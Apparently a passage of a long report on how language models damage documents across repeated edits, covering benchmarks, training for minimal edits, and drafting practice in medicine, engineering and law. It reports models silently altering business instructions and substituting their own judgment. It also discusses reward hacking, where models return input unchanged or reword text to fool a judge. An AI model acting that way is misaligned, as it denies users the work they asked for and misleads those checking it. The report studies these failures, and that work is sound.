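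Spot checks are also a poor defence when one or two rounds do most of the harm, because checking one round then tells an author little about the others. An author who checks every fifth version may approve several good ones and then build on a bad one for four rounds before noticing.

### Long documents, irrelevant files and tools

Three further experiments changed one condition at a time. For GPT-5.4, the results were:

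| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools for files and code | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The two length results come from a smaller test in five fields, without irrelevant files, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows. Each additional 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20.

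The irrelevant files did almost no harm at first. They made a difference of 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20. For the other three models in this experiment, the final difference ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 points. An author who attaches the whole policy folder to every request won't notice the harm in the first few rounds.

All four models that were given tools did worse with them, by about 6 points on average. The models could read, write and delete files and run Python code. They had no tool for replacing a quoted passage, but they could write code to do it. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 percent of its changes to files and wrote the files out directly for about half. GPT-4.1, which lost 9 points, used code for only 10 percent.

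Laban told VentureBeat that generic tools were to blame. Models can't reliably write a correct program on the spot for every file format, he said, so they rewrite whole files instead. He recommended narrower tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of anchored edits, which change only the quoted passage. Anchored edits would also work less well for these tasks than for a handbook, because splitting and re-sorting a ledger affects nearly every line.

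### Missing text and altered text

Damage can mean that something has disappeared or that something is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting each document's parts, such as the ingredients in a recipe:

deletion = 1 − (parts returned ÷ parts in the original)

corruption = (parts returned ÷ parts in the original) − score

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the ratio can't exceed 1. If a recipe with ten ingredients has nine after editing and scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.2.

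By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two weak models, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The formula overstates corruption somewhat, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another still returns the right number of ingredients. The contrast was smaller when the researchers labelled individual failures by type. Deletion then made up 28 percent of the failures for Opus and 43 percent for GPT-4o.

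Better models leave damage that is harder to find. Comparing the word count or the number of headings before and after an edit will reveal a missing section, but not a change from "2–8 °C" to "2–18 °C".

### How far these results apply

The test requires models to undo every change, which nobody does in ordinary editing, and this makes the scores harder to interpret. A low score could come from a mistake in either the edit or the reversal. A model can also score well after a poor first edit, because a half-finished edit may be easy to reverse. In a check of over 12,000 steps, the models attempted the task in 93.8 percent, but in 16.7 percent they attempted only part of it.

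The larger problem for authors is that the test excludes requests with many acceptable results, such as improving the style of a text, because such edits have no unique reverse. "Make this clearer" is one such request. DELEGATE-52 is therefore good evidence that models accidentally damage content while reorganising it, but it doesn't measure how quickly repeated edits add invented deadlines to a procedure. The closest evidence on that comes from Belem and colleagues, who found that increases in certainty compounded when models repeatedly paraphrased medical text.

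Microsoft, Laban's employer, has cautioned against reading too much into the scores. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human involvement and a simplified set of tools. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools built for a specific field. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for the reduction.

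Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months apart and had final scores of 14.7 and 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continued at that rate, models would soon reach the top of the scale. The best models of December 2026 would probably score higher than those tested. The pattern of rare, large failures may last longer, because the better models in the test mostly did better by having critical failures later and less often.

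Newer models can still depart from their instructions in other ways. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 43 percent of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 for 30 percent, compared with an average of 6 percent for the other 13 models.

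Those were single drafts, so they don't show how such changes build up. The changes also look less like accidents. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of them, in three quarters of the cases its replies included an acknowledgement that it had substituted its own judgment. But an author can challenge a change only after noticing it.

### Revisions that break earlier work

DELEGATE-52 has no user who reads a draft and asks for improvements. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested that situation with MR DRE, a set of tasks for deep research agents. These are systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Five of them, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity, wrote reports on questions that experts had supplied with lists of points a good answer should cover. Each agent then revised its report after one of three kinds of feedback:

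- Content feedback asked for one point that the report had missed or covered only partly.
- Format feedback asked for a change of presentation, such as more bullet points.
- A general prompt told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

A language model wrote the first two kinds of feedback, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found it realistic. A model also scored each point on the expert's list as absent, partly covered or fully covered, before and after the revision. From these scores comes the break rate:

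break rate = points covered before whose score fell ÷ points covered before

Partly covered points count too. If a report covers 12 points and three of them get a lower score after the revision, the break rate is 3/12, or 25 percent.

The agents followed instructions well. They supplied the missing point in 90 to 94 percent of cases, and all but Perplexity's made over 90 percent of the format changes. Yet each agent's average break rate across the three kinds of feedback was between 16 and 28 percent. After content feedback, the rate was higher, at 24 to 39 percent.

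A revision can therefore do what the user asked and still leave a worse report. Suppose an expert's list has 20 equally important points and the report fully covers 12, for a score of 60 percent. The revision adds the one point the user asked for, but at a break rate of 25 percent it also damages three of the original 12. If those three disappear, the report covers 10 points and scores 50 percent. If they drop only to partial coverage, it scores 57.5 percent. In the experiment, total coverage fell after content feedback for four of the five agents.

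In one case, the only feedback on a report about Palantir was to vary the sentence length more. The agent dropped a paragraph about the company's move from secrecy to the stock market, and added mentions of 9/11 and travel logs, which aren't in the passage it rewrote. The break rate would reflect the loss if the paragraph held a point on the expert's list, but it isn't designed to count additions. For example, an edit that only changed "regularly" to "twice daily" could have a break rate of zero.

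Later rounds also undid earlier changes. When given one new request per round, the agents made about 90 percent of the changes requested in each round. But by the third revision, Perplexity's reports satisfied only 66 percent of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier feedback was still in the agent's input. The reports also lost citations, and after the general prompt to reflect, 68 percent of Perplexity's reports had none.

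These agents are built to research and write, so a system designed for editing might preserve more. Most of them also used small or fairly old models. A stronger OpenAI agent, tested on only ten questions, still had a break rate of 19 percent after content feedback. The scoring seems sound, since two of the researchers checked 30 points the judge scored as broken and agreed with about 96 percent of its verdicts.

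### A stricter prompt and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and on DR Tulu, an open agent. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into an edit plan. Each entry gave one action (delete, insert or modify), the section, and a quote of up to 18 words to mark the place. The researchers then prompted the agent to make only the listed edits, keep them close to the quoted words, and not rewrite whole sections. In the second, they gave the report and the feedback to a different model, a fairly small Qwen model that follows instructions well and could search the web.

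| Agent and feedback | Break rate with no remedy | With the edit plan | With the separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

After content feedback, the plan cut the break rate by almost half, and the reviser cut it by more than half. Both made the revised reports better than the first drafts. After format feedback, the two remedies barely helped DR Tulu, and coverage still fell slightly for both agents.

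Neither remedy protected the citations reliably. In the OpenAI reports, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 22 percentage points after ordinary content feedback, 26 with the plan and 30 with the reviser, even though the reviser did best on the break rate.

Both methods probably fell short because the prompts asked for the complete revised report, so the model still had to regenerate every paragraph it was supposed to leave alone. The plan contained nearly everything an anchored edit needs, but no program enforced it. As with the preservation clause in code, the instruction reduced unwanted changes but did not eliminate them. The obvious next experiment is to apply the plan with a program.

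### Working rules for many rounds

Each round should start from the last version a person approved, because the model's latest output may contain an unnoticed error that later edits build on. In DELEGATE-52's worst results, about 8 percent of the instructions had become impossible to follow because earlier errors had removed the text they referred to. If a round goes wrong, discarding it and repeating the request from the approved version is safer than asking the model to repair its output, since the repair can introduce new errors.

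A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that one round in ten contains a large failure, and that the author catches three quarters of these failures and repeats those rounds. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 are sound, 75 fail visibly and 25 fail unnoticed. The author accepts 925, of which 25 are bad, or 2.7 percent. Over ten accepted rounds, the chance of having no hidden failure is

0.973¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

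compared with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 without any checks. This assumes that failures are independent, but some documents seem to be harder than others. If a request fails twice on the same passage, the author should edit that passage by hand.

Keep the unedited original, and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous one. The comparison with the previous version shows what this round did, and the comparison with the original catches gradual changes like the slide from "should" to "must". A short record makes the second comparison manageable:

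| Version | Started from | Edit request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Unedited original |
| 1 | 0 | Make the fridge rule clearer | Accepted: "the safe range" → "2–8 °C" |
| 2 | 1 | Change to hourly checks | Accepted: "regularly" → "hourly", "the daily check" → "the hourly check" |
| 3 | 2 | Shorten the section | Rejected: lost the rule on reporting |
| 4 | 2 | Shorten the introduction only | Accepted: two sentences merged |

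After four rounds of editing, the document should differ from the original only in the accepted changes. Anything else in the diff is an edit that nobody approved. If several people work on the file, the approved version also has to include their latest changes.

The author should limit how much text each round can affect. The length experiment suggests giving the model one section instead of the whole handbook, and the experiment with irrelevant files suggests removing old attachments before each request. But the model should still get the definitions and cross-references that the section depends on.

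A round can be narrow in scope and still include several requests. In MR DRE, agents that received several content requests at once broke less existing material than agents that received one, and their reports improved more. Each round meant another rewrite of the whole report, so fewer rounds gave the agents fewer chances to damage it. But GPT-5.2's average score in single round trips fell from 94.0 for tasks that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 for tasks that combined five. It seems reasonable to send several small corrections to one section together, and to give a reorganisation its own round.

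The whole document needs rechecking after every round, including changes from earlier rounds. The agents in MR DRE lost content even when the feedback concerned only the format, and they undid improvements that the user had already requested. If a program applies anchored edits, a diff will quickly show that the other passages are unchanged, and the author can concentrate on whether those passages still agree with the new text. If the model returns a full rewrite, every sentence needs checking again. The record of accepted changes can serve as a checklist. After version 4, for example, the author or a program should confirm that the fridge rule still contains "2–8 °C", "hourly" and "should".

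Before a long job, an author can also run a small version of the DELEGATE-52 test on a copy. The model could split the handbook into one file per room, with a list of the original order, and a new session could then merge the files back together. A diff against the original shows what the model damaged. Repeating this several times with different reversible tasks is useful because the first round trip will often cause no damage.

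## Training models to change less

A preservation clause helps only if someone puts it in the prompt. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested models on repairing programs with planted bugs, normally with an instruction to make minimal changes. Without that instruction, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed lines that were necessary for the repair fell by 40 percentage points. Training can make small edits the default instead, and researchers have tried several ways of doing this with models that repair code.

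### What models learn from tests alone

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the code passes its tests, a one-line repair and a complete rewrite that both pass get the same score.

This seems to encourage over-editing. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on such a score. Its pass rate on repairs to Verilog, a chip-design language, rose from 57.4 to 68.4 percent, but the share of repairs that worked and were no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7 to 8.5 percent.

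Models trained this way also change code that has nothing wrong with it. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models to debug 1,512 correct programs. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model left 30.6 percent of them unchanged before the training and 19.3 percent after it.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that training on tests alone teaches models to edit more. Their results on buggy test programs are less clear. After this training, one smaller model's average repair shrank slightly, from 15.3 lines to 13.8, but a smaller share of the lines it changed was necessary. That share also fell for the two larger models they trained.

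### Four methods on one small model

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs with smaller edits. They planted one to ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs for training, then tested the model on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds.

- **Imitation:** the model learned to reproduce the known minimal repairs.
- **Filtered imitation:** it generated eight repairs per program and learned from the three smallest that worked.
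- **Preference training:** it learned to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** it made 16 attempts per program, and working repairs scored higher the less they changed.

| Method | Familiar bugs: passed | New kinds: passed | New kinds: mean excess distance | General coding score, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
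| Filtered imitation | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Imitation apparently taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug. The trained model has the lowest excess distance on new kinds of bug, but that average covers only repairs that passed, and fewer than half did. Imitation also cut the model's score on a separate coding test by almost half, from 32.6 percent.

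On new kinds of bug, preference training and reinforcement learning differed by only two repaired functions out of 400, but the repairs from reinforcement learning had little more than half as much excess. The gap widened when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program. The untrained model had a pass rate of 74.5 percent and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning left the pass rate almost unchanged at 75.3 percent and cut the excess to 0.024, while preference training lowered the pass rate to 64.0 percent.

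A model can learn to make smaller edits without being fully retrained. Reinforcement learning on an adapter, a small set of added weights, reached a pass rate of 79.7 percent and an excess of 0.051. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal editing is more a preference about style than a new skill. That would also explain why adding one clause to a prompt can make a model's edits so much smaller.

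The preference for smaller edits carried over to real bugs in Java, although the models were trained on planted bugs in Python. The four-billion-parameter model's average repair shrank from 51.9 token edits to 35.3. Even after training, both models failed to fix most of the bugs. The four-billion-parameter model fixed 7.0 percent, compared with 7.4 percent before training, and a 14-billion-parameter model fixed 14.5 percent.

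### Showing the model where to edit

Imitation can work better if the training examples also show the model which parts to leave alone. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared buggy and fixed programs token by token to show the model what to preserve. Models trained this way fixed more bugs and made smaller edits than models trained by ordinary imitation.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, split program repair between two models. One marks the lines that look faulty, and the other uses those marks to repair the program. GPT-4o alone fixed 62.8 percent of programs, and only 27.4 percent of the lines in its versions came from the original. When a small trained model marked the lines that looked faulty, GPT-4o fixed 67.6 percent, and the share of original lines rose to 48.7 percent.

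They also trained their own repair model to prefer smaller changes, with little effect. The share of original lines rose from 56.8 to 57.2 percent, and the share of programs fixed slipped from 32.1 to 32.0 percent. Training it to use the marked locations had a much larger effect on both. This fits the prompt experiment in which the instruction "locate the bug, then fix it" reduced excess editing, and suggests that some over-editing happens because the model hasn't located the bug.

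### When a wrong repair scores higher than a correct one

The reinforcement learning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment depends on a simple reward. A repair that fails its tests earns −0.2. A repair that passes earns

r = 0.1 − e

where e is the excess distance.

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes, no excess | 0.10 |
| Passes, excess of 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes, excess of 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Passes, excess of 0.30 | −0.20 |
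| Passes, excess of 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fails | −0.20 |

A correct repair therefore scores worse than a wrong one when its excess is above 0.3. In a 100-token function with a one-token bug, a model exceeds that threshold by inserting about 44 unnecessary tokens.

The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts to repair a program fail and one works, with an excess of 0.4. The average reward is about −0.206. The failures score slightly above that and the working repair scores well below it, so training makes the only working repair less likely.

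This reward can be justified because a failed repair shows up as soon as someone runs the tests, while a bulky repair can pass them and still change behaviour that no test covers. But it also penalises legitimate large repairs, which made up about 18 percent of the unusually large repairs in the audit.

The harsh penalty did no visible harm in the experiment. A model rewarded only for passing reached 73.5 percent on new kinds of bug, with an excess of 0.189, and the full reward gave better results on both measures. That may not hold elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues point out that the correct fix for a planted bug is also a minimal edit, so rewarding small changes helps the model find it.

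For documents, it seems reasonable to rank some successful edits below failed ones. If a model leaves "regularly" as vague as it was, the author has to ask again. If it makes the sentence clear by inventing a deadline, staff may be bound by it. But the distance measure can penalize a harmful edit less than a harmless one. The fridge sentence has 15 words, so changing "should" to "must" when no edit was needed gives an excess of 1/15, or about 0.07. If a checker passed that edit, it would still earn a reward of 0.03. A harmless rewrite into four bullet points would score far lower.

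### Edit precision

A better measure would separate necessary changes from unnecessary ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* defines two scores for this:

edit precision = changed lines that the repairs needed ÷ all changed lines

recall = bugs repaired ÷ bugs planted

A program checks each bug separately by applying the model's edit for that bug and the reference repairs for all the others. If the tests pass, the bug counts as repaired. The program then looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still works and counts only those lines as needed. It allows a line or two more than the reference repair, so that it penalises rewriting but not every small difference.

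If a program has two one-line bugs, a model that fixes both by changing eight lines has 25 percent precision, because only two of those changes were needed, and 100 percent recall. A model that fixes only one of the bugs, by changing a single line, has 100 percent precision and 50 percent recall.

Precision and pass rates can rank models differently. On a harder set of bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3 percent of the tasks with a precision of 60.9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8 percent with a precision of 77.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both measures, passing 85.1 percent with a precision of 77.8 percent. All three were told to change as little as possible. Experienced programmers also rated how targeted the repairs were, and their ratings largely agreed with the precision scores (a correlation of 0.72).

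The same idea works for documents if a person or a judge decides which changes have support. The fridge edit made five changes, and the storage policy supports one of them, so its precision is one in five. Unlike excess distance, precision counts "must" as a full error.

### Rewards that put the repair first

Ke and colleagues train a model to repair programs with a reward that never ranks a wrong repair above a correct one. A wrong repair gets 0, and a correct one gets 1 minus a small penalty, which is larger for repairs that change more than the model's other correct attempts. In their best setting, the penalty is at most 0.05, so any correct repair gets at least 0.95. The penalty also applies only when at least 80 percent of the attempts at a program succeed.

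Even a penalty of 0.05 matters, because training compares attempts at the same program, and when all of them work, only size distinguishes them. With the penalty, the seven-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Python bugs rose from 86.3 to 91.2 percent, and the share of repairs that worked and were no larger than the reference rose from 60.7 to 81.6 percent. Training on tests alone lowered that share to 47.4 percent.

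The small size of the penalty may matter more than the 80 percent condition. Removing the condition changed the pass rate by less than one program out of 164, to 90.7 percent. Keeping the condition but allowing a penalty of up to 0.25 resulted in a pass rate of 88.8 percent.

Zhan and colleagues instead reward edit precision directly. Two thirds of their reward depends on passing the tests, and one third on a combination of precision and recall. These are their results for the four-billion-parameter model:

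| Training | Passed | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| Tests and a size penalty | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| Tests, precision and recall | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |

The size penalty in the third row is the one from Ke and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues argue that such penalties lead to fewer correct repairs, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it works. Their evidence is mixed. Compared with training on tests alone, the penalty lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points for this model and by 4.6 points for a nine-billion-parameter model, but raised it by one point for a 27-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues didn't test the reward that Zhu and colleagues used.

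After the same training, the largest of these models had a precision of 79.2 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-5.6 Sol passed more of the tasks (86.1 percent against 79.3 percent). Although the training used only single-line bugs, it also helped the nine-billion-parameter model solve more real problems in large software projects (32.7 percent, up from 25.9 percent).

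Most writers can't train the model they use, but they may be able to get some of the benefit through the prompt. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the small trained model's written reasoning about each bug, its precision rose by 4.6 points and its pass rate by 1.2. They suspect the useful part is naming the faulty line and weighing whether each edit is worth keeping.

### Earning the reward by changing nothing

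A model can satisfy a reward for preservation by returning its input. In the formula r = 0.1 − e, the excess e is negative for an unchanged program, because it differs less from the input than the known repair does. If that repair has a distance of 0.01, the formula alone would give the unchanged program 0.11, more than a perfect fix, but the program fails the tests and gets −0.2 instead. In the reward that Ke and colleagues use, it gets 0.

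Tests can miss milder versions of the problem. When Zhan and colleagues combined the test score with precision but not recall, the edits became smaller and more precise, but the model passed 52.3 percent of the tasks instead of 55.3 percent.

Sometimes a model should change nothing. Even the best-trained models in that study altered about half of the correct programs they received, and GPT-5.6 Sol altered 52 percent. An author who asks a model to improve a sentence that is already clear can expect something similar, though the exact rate may differ for prose.

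The models that learned restraint kept looking for errors. On correct programs, the trained nine-billion-parameter model raised 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 4.7 for the untrained one. It left 68 percent of programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it considered the most possibilities, compared with 21 percent in the quarter where it considered the fewest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests asking a model to list and test its objections to a sentence before it decides whether to edit.

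### Why documents are harder to reward

All of these rewards depend on tests that determine whether an edit succeeded. No program can determine whether a handbook sentence has become clearer, and without such a test, a model can most reliably earn a reward for preservation by returning the sentence unchanged.

Planted errors would avoid this problem for corrections. A developer could insert a wrong cross-reference or a contradictory date into a sound document and reward the model for restoring the original. That would train the model to proofread, but not to clarify "regularly" without inventing a schedule. The imitation result also suggests that a model may learn to undo only the kinds of error it has seen.

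A model judge could score clarity and faithfulness together, but training would then reward any errors the judge misses. Kaliutau found that judges missed changed commitments much more often when the rest of the passage was also reworded. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to reword more, because the judge would then miss more changes of meaning. If human raters like added detail, training on their ratings could teach the model to add details that aren't in the source.

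Programs can partly check whether an edit is faithful, for example by testing whether the text outside the permitted passage is unchanged and whether every new number appears in the supplied material. Developers could combine those checks with a partial reward when the model keeps a vague word and asks the author about it. The closest evidence that the partial reward might work comes from question answering, where a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers.

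### What developers intend and what models do

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training.

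Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. With that aim, a model editing the fridge sentence might keep "regularly" because the schedule is the author's decision, or add "twice daily" because new staff would find it useful.

They also warn that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, for example, might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. Similarly, a crude rule against adding anything could make a model reluctant to make edits that people need. In the code experiments, training for restraint with reinforcement learning left general coding ability intact, but training by imitation did not, so avoiding this kind of side effect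 depends on the training method.

The constitution describes how Claude is meant to behave, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not behave that way. In tests, its behaviour varies with the task and the model. Claude Opus 4.6 over-edited least in Zhu and colleagues' test with the plain prompt, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 often altered AlShikh's instructions without mentioning it.

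An author choosing between models is therefore better off testing them than comparing their developers' documents. A small test could use 20 sentences that are already clear and 20 with one planted mistake each, all with the same plain request to improve them. The first set shows how often a model leaves good text alone, and the second shows whether it still corrects mistakes.

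## Drafting practice in medicine, engineering, law and research

Doctors, engineers, lawyers and researchers write documents in which an editor can't change certain words for the sake of style. Each field has its own customs about which words those are, who may change them and how to record the change. Most of these customs are older than language models, and the rules about using models are still developing.

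### Clinical notes and letters

One wrong or missing word can change the meaning of a clinical note. Avant's *AI scribes in practice* lists mistakes doctors had seen in the output of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. One scribe recorded the wrong side for a breast cancer. Another replaced irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, with olmesartan. A letter left out the word "not", so a patient without epilepsy appeared to have it. A line at the bottom showed that the doctor hadn't read the letter before it was sent. An editor should therefore not change negations, sides of the body, drug names, doses, measurements or any wording that shows a diagnosis is uncertain.

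The clinician responsible for a note has authority over its content. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, requires them to check what an AI scribe produces. The 2024 version of Ahpra's *Case studies* describes a scribe that added a plausible diagnosis to a patient's notes and referral letter. Ahpra considers such a tool a medical device because it suggested a diagnosis, so the country's medical device regulator should oversee it. An unsupported addition can therefore affect a tool's legal status as well as the quality of a letter. Prictor (2026), in *We need to regulate the 'Wild West' of medical AI scribes*, estimates that around 40 percent of Australian general practitioners may use scribes, and argues for tighter rules.

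When someone corrects a saved note, electronic record systems usually keep the old version and record who made the change and when. That history may not show how an error got into the first version. Australia's ABC News reported one such error in August 2026 (Cockburn (2026), in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*). Rebecca Green had agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her appointment with a urologist. A letter to her family doctor later stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that the false statement would harm her case.

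*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but couldn't determine exactly how the claim had entered it. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription. According to *Is AI A-OK*, scribes record the consultation, convert the speech to text, and then generate a note or letter from that text. The software may have transcribed a word incorrectly, or a model may have added the claim when generating the letter. If the clinic kept the transcript, it could check which of these happened.

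### What the clinical error rates measure

AI scribes and record summarisers draft new text from speech or records. They have no finished document to preserve, so their error rates do not measure how often models make errors when editing. These tools still help show what kinds of content models invent and what a hospital can do about it.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated a tool that summarises patient records in a system of seven hospitals. They built an automated detector that split the summaries into single facts and checked each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with doctors' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 facts.

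That is about seven flagged facts per summary, so the headline doesn't mean that 88 percent of the summaries were clean. The detector also makes mistakes, and it disagreed with the doctors on about 3 percent of the facts in the five test summaries. If it is wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be from about 9 to 15 percent, depending on whether its mistakes are false alarms or misses. That estimate is based on only five summaries.

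In the same study, when the tool generated a second summary of a record, it had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. A doctor who reruns a request therefore can't rely on having checked the earlier version.

Other studies give very different numbers, partly because they count different things. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information. Asgari and colleagues found it in only 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. But if 1.47 percent of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one is

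1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the two results may be closer than they look. Both studies used models that are now old.

In the emergency summaries, inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient. Plans contain follow-up times, tests and treatments, the same sort of detail that models add to procedures. Most of the errors were unlikely to do much harm, and their average harm score was 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7. Asgari and colleagues, however, classed 44 percent of the inventions they found as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

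*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* (Stanford University, 2026) reported better results from a small pilot of a tool that drafted discharge summaries. Doctors found the drafts safe and errors rare. The pilot ran on one hospital unit from August to October 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more recent model. The doctors who used the drafts reported the errors themselves, so the results probably omit any they overlooked. Doctors in other trials did overlook some kinds of error.

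A nursing team in Taiwan found a more dependable way to keep numbers accurate. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that sometimes generated an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers first told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped sending vital signs through the model and had the software display the recorded values directly. The model continued to summarise written reports, where it seemed more reliable. An author can likewise keep a handbook's temperature limits in a table that the model never edits.

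Protocols are more like the handbook than notes are, because staff have to follow them. In a clinic, a named lead or committee usually approves the thresholds. In a clinical trial, the sponsor normally changes the protocol through a formal amendment, which an ethics committee reviews. An edit that turns "regularly" into "twice daily" would put every site that checks once a day in violation of the protocol.

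### Engineering requirements

In a specification, a number becomes an obligation. Suppose a clinic orders a fridge monitor, and one of its requirements is:

> The monitor shall alert staff promptly when the temperature leaves the safe range.

If a model edits a clinic's requirement for a fridge monitor and changes "promptly" to "within 30 seconds", the supplier has to design for that figure, test against it and possibly charge more. The clinic might then have grounds to reject a monitor that takes 40 seconds, although nobody there had a reason to want 30. The original requirement is also poor, because no one can test "promptly". But the right figure depends on how fast the fridge warms up and how soon someone can reach it, which an editor can't work out from the sentence.

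Engineers usually reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. An editor must not swap these words or alter values, units, tolerances and operating conditions. Splitting a requirement can also cause errors, because each requirement normally has a number that links it to part of the design and to a test. A model that splits requirement 12 and renumbers the rest could leave every later test linked to the wrong requirement.

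When nobody has settled a value yet, engineers write "to be determined", or TBD. A useful TBD has a number of its own and an entry in a list:

> The monitor shall alert staff within [TBD-4] seconds when the temperature leaves the safe range.

| Entry | What is missing | Who will supply it | Due | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-4 | Longest acceptable delay | Vaccine lead, after a warming test | 14 March | Choice of sensor, alarm test |

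The list is more useful than a blank in a draft because it names a person and a date. It also shows the supplier what is missing, so they can ask for the figure before building anything. The premature "shall" statements in the Bulldog documents were written without this stage.

A model that fills in a TBD does more damage than one that adds a number elsewhere, because it also removes the sign that a decision is pending. A simple program can check for this by listing the TBD entries before and after the edit and rejecting the edit if any has disappeared without an approved value.

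The engineer responsible for a requirement usually proposes its value and shows the analysis or test behind it. The customer or a group of project managers and engineers then approves it. After they approve a version, any change goes through a change request that gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the affected parts. A model can draft that request, but its change log doesn't replace the approval. The customer's contract and the company's security rules often determine whether engineers may give the text to an outside model.

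### Contracts

An editor needs both parties' permission to change what a contract commits them to. Suppose a clinic's maintenance contract says the supplier "shall repair the fridge promptly after notice". The clinic's lawyer asks a model to tidy the draft, and the model replaces "promptly" with "within 24 hours". This may suit the clinic, but it is a new commercial term. The two sides may have chosen "promptly" because they couldn't agree on a number.

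Lawyers leave agreed clauses alone unless their client wants to reopen them. Elsewhere, they take particular care with amounts, deadlines, exceptions, cross-references and the choice between "shall" and "may". Defined terms also have to stay the same throughout, so the usual advice to avoid repetition is wrong for them. If a contract defines "Equipment" and a model changes one mention to "appliances" for variety, a reader may later argue that the two words mean different things.

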